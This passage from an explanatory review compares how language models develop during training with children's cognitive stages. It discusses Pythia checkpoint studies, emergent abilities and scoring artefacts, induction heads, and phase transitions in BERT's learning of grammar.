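To separate the explanations, researchers could test early and late abilities in both text and visual form, using newly written questions. A model might be given an exact description of where each cup moved, then a video of the same movements. Mechanical problems could come as text or as unlabeled diagrams. Children of different ages would have to take both versions to establish which abilities come first. If models did well on the text and badly on the visual versions at every level, the problem would be vision. If they still did worse on the early abilities in text, the reversal would come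 from their reasoning, and better vision would not remove it.

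## Does a model pass through stages during training?

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are separate models, so comparing them is like comparing a ten-year-old with a different person who is twenty. The older person may know more because of age or better schooling. Researchers can instead track a single model by testing checkpoints from one training run, as Siegler and Jenkins tracked individual children who were learning to add.

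*CogLM* compared only finished models, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. *The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* (2025) recommends testing at regular intervals during training. Studies of human likeness often skip this step, partly because few developers release suitable checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Much of the research therefore uses Pythia, a set of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same text in the same order, and their developers saved 154 checkpoints of each, so researchers can separate the effects of training and size.

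Researchers can test a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model, as often as they like because testing doesn't change it. A child, by contrast, may learn something from taking a test.

### Forty-eight models learning grammar

In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 models of the same design, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, on the same collection of Wikipedia articles. Each model started from different random settings. Every 100 training steps, the researchers gave each model 96 language tests made up of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They counted an answer as right if the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

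All the models ended up better than guessing on 64 of the tests, and they learned these in a similar order. The average correlation between two models' orders was 0.74, where 1 would mean identical orders.

The researchers could match only three of the tests to data from children, which came from recordings of 54 Hebrew speakers aged 18 months to almost six years. The children first produced simple sentences such as "The boy sang", then questions such as "What sound does a cow make?", and then relative clauses such as "The boy that I saw sang". On the matching English tests, 46 of the 48 models reached the pass mark in the same order.

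If each of the 48 models had learned the three skills in a random order, only about eight would have matched the children. But the models had the same design and training text, so their results show that this kind of model reliably learns the skills in this order, and don't count as 48 independent confirmations. Since there are only six possible orders, the match with children could still be a coincidence. Evanson and colleagues also could not tell whether the models learned simple sentences first because they are simple or because they are more common in text.

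The models also learned the skills in parallel. In 95 per cent of the tests, performance began to improve within the first 300 steps, including on skills that the models mastered late. A pass mark can make parallel learning look like a sequence. Suppose a model starts at 50 per cent on three skills and improves by 5, 2 and 1 percentage points per thousand steps. It will reach a pass mark of 55 per cent after 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 steps, although it started learning all three at once.

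The pass mark was 55 per cent, on tests where guessing gives 50. The models probably never learned the grammar of relative clauses. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can choose "is" by matching the verb to the nearest noun. That shortcut fails in "The cat of the ladies is hungry". When the nouns in sentences with relative clauses differed in number like this, the models did no better than guessing. A larger GPT-2, trained on about 200 times as much text, got more than 75 per cent of such cases right.

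The order also depends on what counts as learning a skill. When Evanson and colleagues counted a skill as learned once a model reached 90 per cent of its final score, agreement in simple sentences was one of the last skills the models learned, and long-distance questions were one of the first. They point out that a model with a low final score can reach this mark early by luck.

### A window of rapid development

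Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024), in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested all 1,232 Pythia checkpoints on four abilities. One test covered grammar, and another used a text version of Raven's matrices, in which the test taker completes a pattern in a grid. The other two tested whether the models handled numbers and categories as people do. People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together, so the researchers checked whether the models represented close numbers as more alike. They also checked whether the models treated a pigeon as a more typical bird than an ostrich, as people do.

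Most of the development took place between 100 million and 20 billion tokens of training, out of 286 billion. Before this window, the models' test results changed little. Afterwards, results for numbers and concepts became unstable, while grammar and pattern completion kept improving. Shah and colleagues compare the model at the start of the window to a newborn child, who already has the structure needed to learn quickly. They think later training does more to improve prediction, an engineering goal, than to make the models resemble people.

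The models improved at grammar mainly between 250 million and 7 billion tokens, and at pattern completion between 1 and 20 billion. Children also acquire language before their abstract reasoning improves at school, but the researchers call this match weak. The two periods overlap for 6 billion tokens, and with only two abilities, the order could match by chance. The researchers also relied on existing research on children and didn't give any children the same tests. They accept that the order of the training text might have affected the results, though they consider this unlikely.

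*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) similarly found that, after an abrupt change during training, models processed sentences less like people do. So more training does not always bring a model closer to a human adult.

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates learning the forms of words from learning their meanings. The researchers gave Pythia and another open model, OLMo 3, the start of a sentence, such as "I love", and compared the probabilities of "books" and "book" as the next word. The Pythia models began to learn word forms before 100 million tokens of training and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion, when they gave the right form about 30 times the probability of the wrong one. To study meanings, the researchers measured how closely a word's internal representation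 resembled its representation in the finished model. That resemblance began to increase well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion.

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models master word forms before meanings. But they measured the learning of forms by the model's answers, and the learning of meanings by how close the model was to its own final state. A model may be able to use a representation long before the representation stops changing, so the two measures could produce this order even if the model learned both together. The study also divides learning into a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau. Almost any skill could follow such a curve, so this pattern is weak evidence of different forms of thinking.

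Pythia models are also trained on far more language than any child hears. The BabyLM challenge encourages researchers to train models on more realistic amounts. For this challenge, Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil (*Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models*, 2025) used a collection of 100 million words and made ten passes through it. They trained one model on text alone and another on text and captioned pictures, saving checkpoints as they went.

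The text-only model reached its best grammar score, 74.8 per cent, after 100 million words of training. The best score for the model trained with pictures was 73.8 per cent. Pictures helped on tests of everyday knowledge and of keeping track of objects. So what a model learns from similar amounts of language depends on what else is in its training, and a timetable from one model may not apply to another.

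*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) argues that similar learning curves are only correlational evidence that models and children change for the same reasons. To test this, researchers need to alter the training, for example by changing the order of the text, and check whether development changes as a theory predicts.

### Sudden gains and how researchers score them

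Sudden improvement would be better evidence for stages than a steady rise. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects many apparent examples, and defines an ability as "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did much better. Google's LaMDA models improved similarly at 68 billion parameters.

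These jumps are differences between finished models of different sizes, so each model may have improved gradually during its own training. Wei and colleagues also point out that the size at which an ability appears can vary. Better training data, for example, might allow a smaller model to acquire it.

The scoring can create a jump too, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, showed. The effect is the same one that exaggerated the differences between models on Kosinski's 16-question tasks. If a model gets each of L steps right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets them all right is

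P(all right) = p^L

The table shows what happens with ten steps.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The model's average number of mistakes falls at a constant rate. But if only perfect answers get credit, its success rate jumps from 11 to 60 per cent.

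Schaeffer and colleagues found this effect in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. Testing with more questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact answer and the other the right choice from a list. The researchers also created sudden "abilities" in image-processing networks by counting only the images that a network reproduced with less than a certain error.

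All-or-nothing scores are still useful. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, so a customer cares about the chance of getting every digit right. But a jump in that chance is poor evidence that the model has started to think differently. The same caution applies to children, since many of Piaget's tasks require several steps and researchers often score them as pass or fail.

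Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that all sudden gains are illusions, and later work has found some that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on two collections of exam questions at checkpoints during training. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls during training. Scores improved only once the loss fell below a certain point. The same was true of two continuous measures, one of which was the probability the model gave to the right answer.

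Statistics can also hide a jump. If four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used gives an emergence score of only 8.5. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this falls below their threshold, despite the final jump of 70 points.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports evidence closer to what psychologists look for in children. When researchers trained the same model from different random starts and tested it on addition, the results formed two clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. So models tended either to have this ability or to lack it. As with children, though, this may only mean that some had learned a good method for one task.

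### Circuits that form abruptly

Researchers can look inside the model for the cause of a sudden gain. The best-known case involves induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern. If a story mentions "Zelda Quill" and later says "Zelda", an induction head looks up the word that followed the earlier "Zelda" and makes "Quill" a more likely continuation. This works even if the name never appeared in the model's training data. The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. The first records which word came before each position, and the second uses that record to find the right place.

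Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 models during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, and at the same time the model became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict what comes later. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, reports that the change happened at about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training and that this measure rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4.

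Olsson and colleagues also altered the models' design so that induction heads formed at a different time, and in-context learning improved at that time instead. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is mainly correlational, so other mechanisms may matter more there.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports an even sharper change in a controlled experiment. A small model stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy on a task with two possible answers, then suddenly reached 99.99 per cent when its induction circuit formed. It also succeeded with examples and labels it had not seen in training, so it had not just memorised the answers.

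The circuit's two-part design partly explains the order of development. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes five stages in a small model. The model first learns common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns. Next, heads that attend to the previous token begin to form, followed by induction heads. Researchers identified a fifth stage but did not determine what mainly changed in it.

*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports a similar progression in an artificial language. At first the model used only its early layers and the statistics of two or three neighbouring symbols. Later its middle layers came to represent the deeper structure of a sentence, and the layers after them refined the prediction. Because the researchers had designed the language, they could calculate every statistical pattern the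 model might learn from, which is not possible with natural language.

These changes are real, but they are narrower than a Piagetian stage. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time, which is good evidence of a reorganisation. But these measures all describe the text that one model produced, so they do not show that reasoning about objects, numbers and other people changed together.

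### Who or what is developing?

A checkpoint records a model at one moment, so it cannot develop. The closest match to a growing child is a training run, the series of checkpoints from the model's random initial weights to its finished state. A family of models of different sizes is more like a group of siblings, and the largest is not necessarily the oldest, since a smaller model may have had just as much training.

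One difference between a training run and a childhood is that developers can return to an old checkpoint and train two different models from it. They can also combine models. In the BabyLM study, the model trained with pictures began to lose some of its grammar late in training. Takmaz and colleagues merged it with the text-only model by averaging their parameters, giving the text-only model 30 per cent of the weight. This partly restored its grammar without greatly harming its performance with pictures. The merged model has two training histories, so it has no single age, even when age is measured in tokens.

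Further training can also make a model worse at something it could already do. In one experiment that Wei and colleagues describe, training to follow instructions reduced performance in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, although it helped a model with 68 billion. Children forget things too, but a scale on which each stage includes the abilities of earlier ones cannot easily describe a model that may lose those abilities with further training.

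The system that people use includes instructions and tools as well as the model. A user can improve its answers within minutes by adding a few worked examples to the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Asking a model to write out its reasoning also improved its answers to mathematical word problems, but only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Lu and colleagues, who attribute apparent emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. If they are right, some of these abilities depend on the prompt as well as the model, and a test without the prompt would miss them.

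A model can do better with a different prompt or a new tool without having developed, just as a child can do better with a hint or a pencil. Someone studying development should therefore follow one training run and keep the prompt and tools the same.

### The strongest case for real phases

The best evidence that training has phases comes from an experiment on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tracked how strongly BERT's attention heads linked grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. These links formed abruptly between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The model then began to do well on difficult grammar tests. Both changes also appeared on continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain them.

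When the researchers then trained BERT with a penalty for making such links, the later improvement on difficult grammar did not happen. This answers Brainerd's objection that stages merely describe behaviour, because the researchers measured the internal structure separately and showed that the behaviour depended on it. It also goes further than Evanson and colleagues, who found that skills emerged in an order but did not block an early skill to see whether a later one would fail.

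The timing of the blocking also mattered. Blocking the links for only the first 3,000 steps made the model better later, though the advantage faded with longer training. Blocking them beyond about 6,000 steps, when the model switched to a different strategy, did lasting damage. Chen and colleagues compare this to a critical period, a limited time in which a learner must acquire something to learn it well. Rewarding the links throughout training helped at first but hurt later performance, so strengthening an early structure does not always help what develops later.

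By the criteria psychologists use for children, this is a good case for a real phase in learning grammar, because the change is abrupt, it has a known internal cause, and a later ability depends on it. Induction heads are similar evidence for a phase in the development of in-context learning, which is useful for many kinds of text. Neither case shows that thinking about many different subjects changes together, as Piaget's theory requires.

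Some phases also recur. Kendiukhov describes research in which a model was trained further on new facts. It first formed a rough, unstable circuit for them, which then became more efficient. A model can repeat this process whenever it learns something new, whereas in Piaget's theory a child passes through each stage only once.

The phases may also come too early to help compare finished models. OLMo 3 trained on 5.9 trillion tokens. If its induction heads formed after 5 billion, as in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, they formed within the first thousandth of its training. Nearly all the differences between finished models would then have arisen later.
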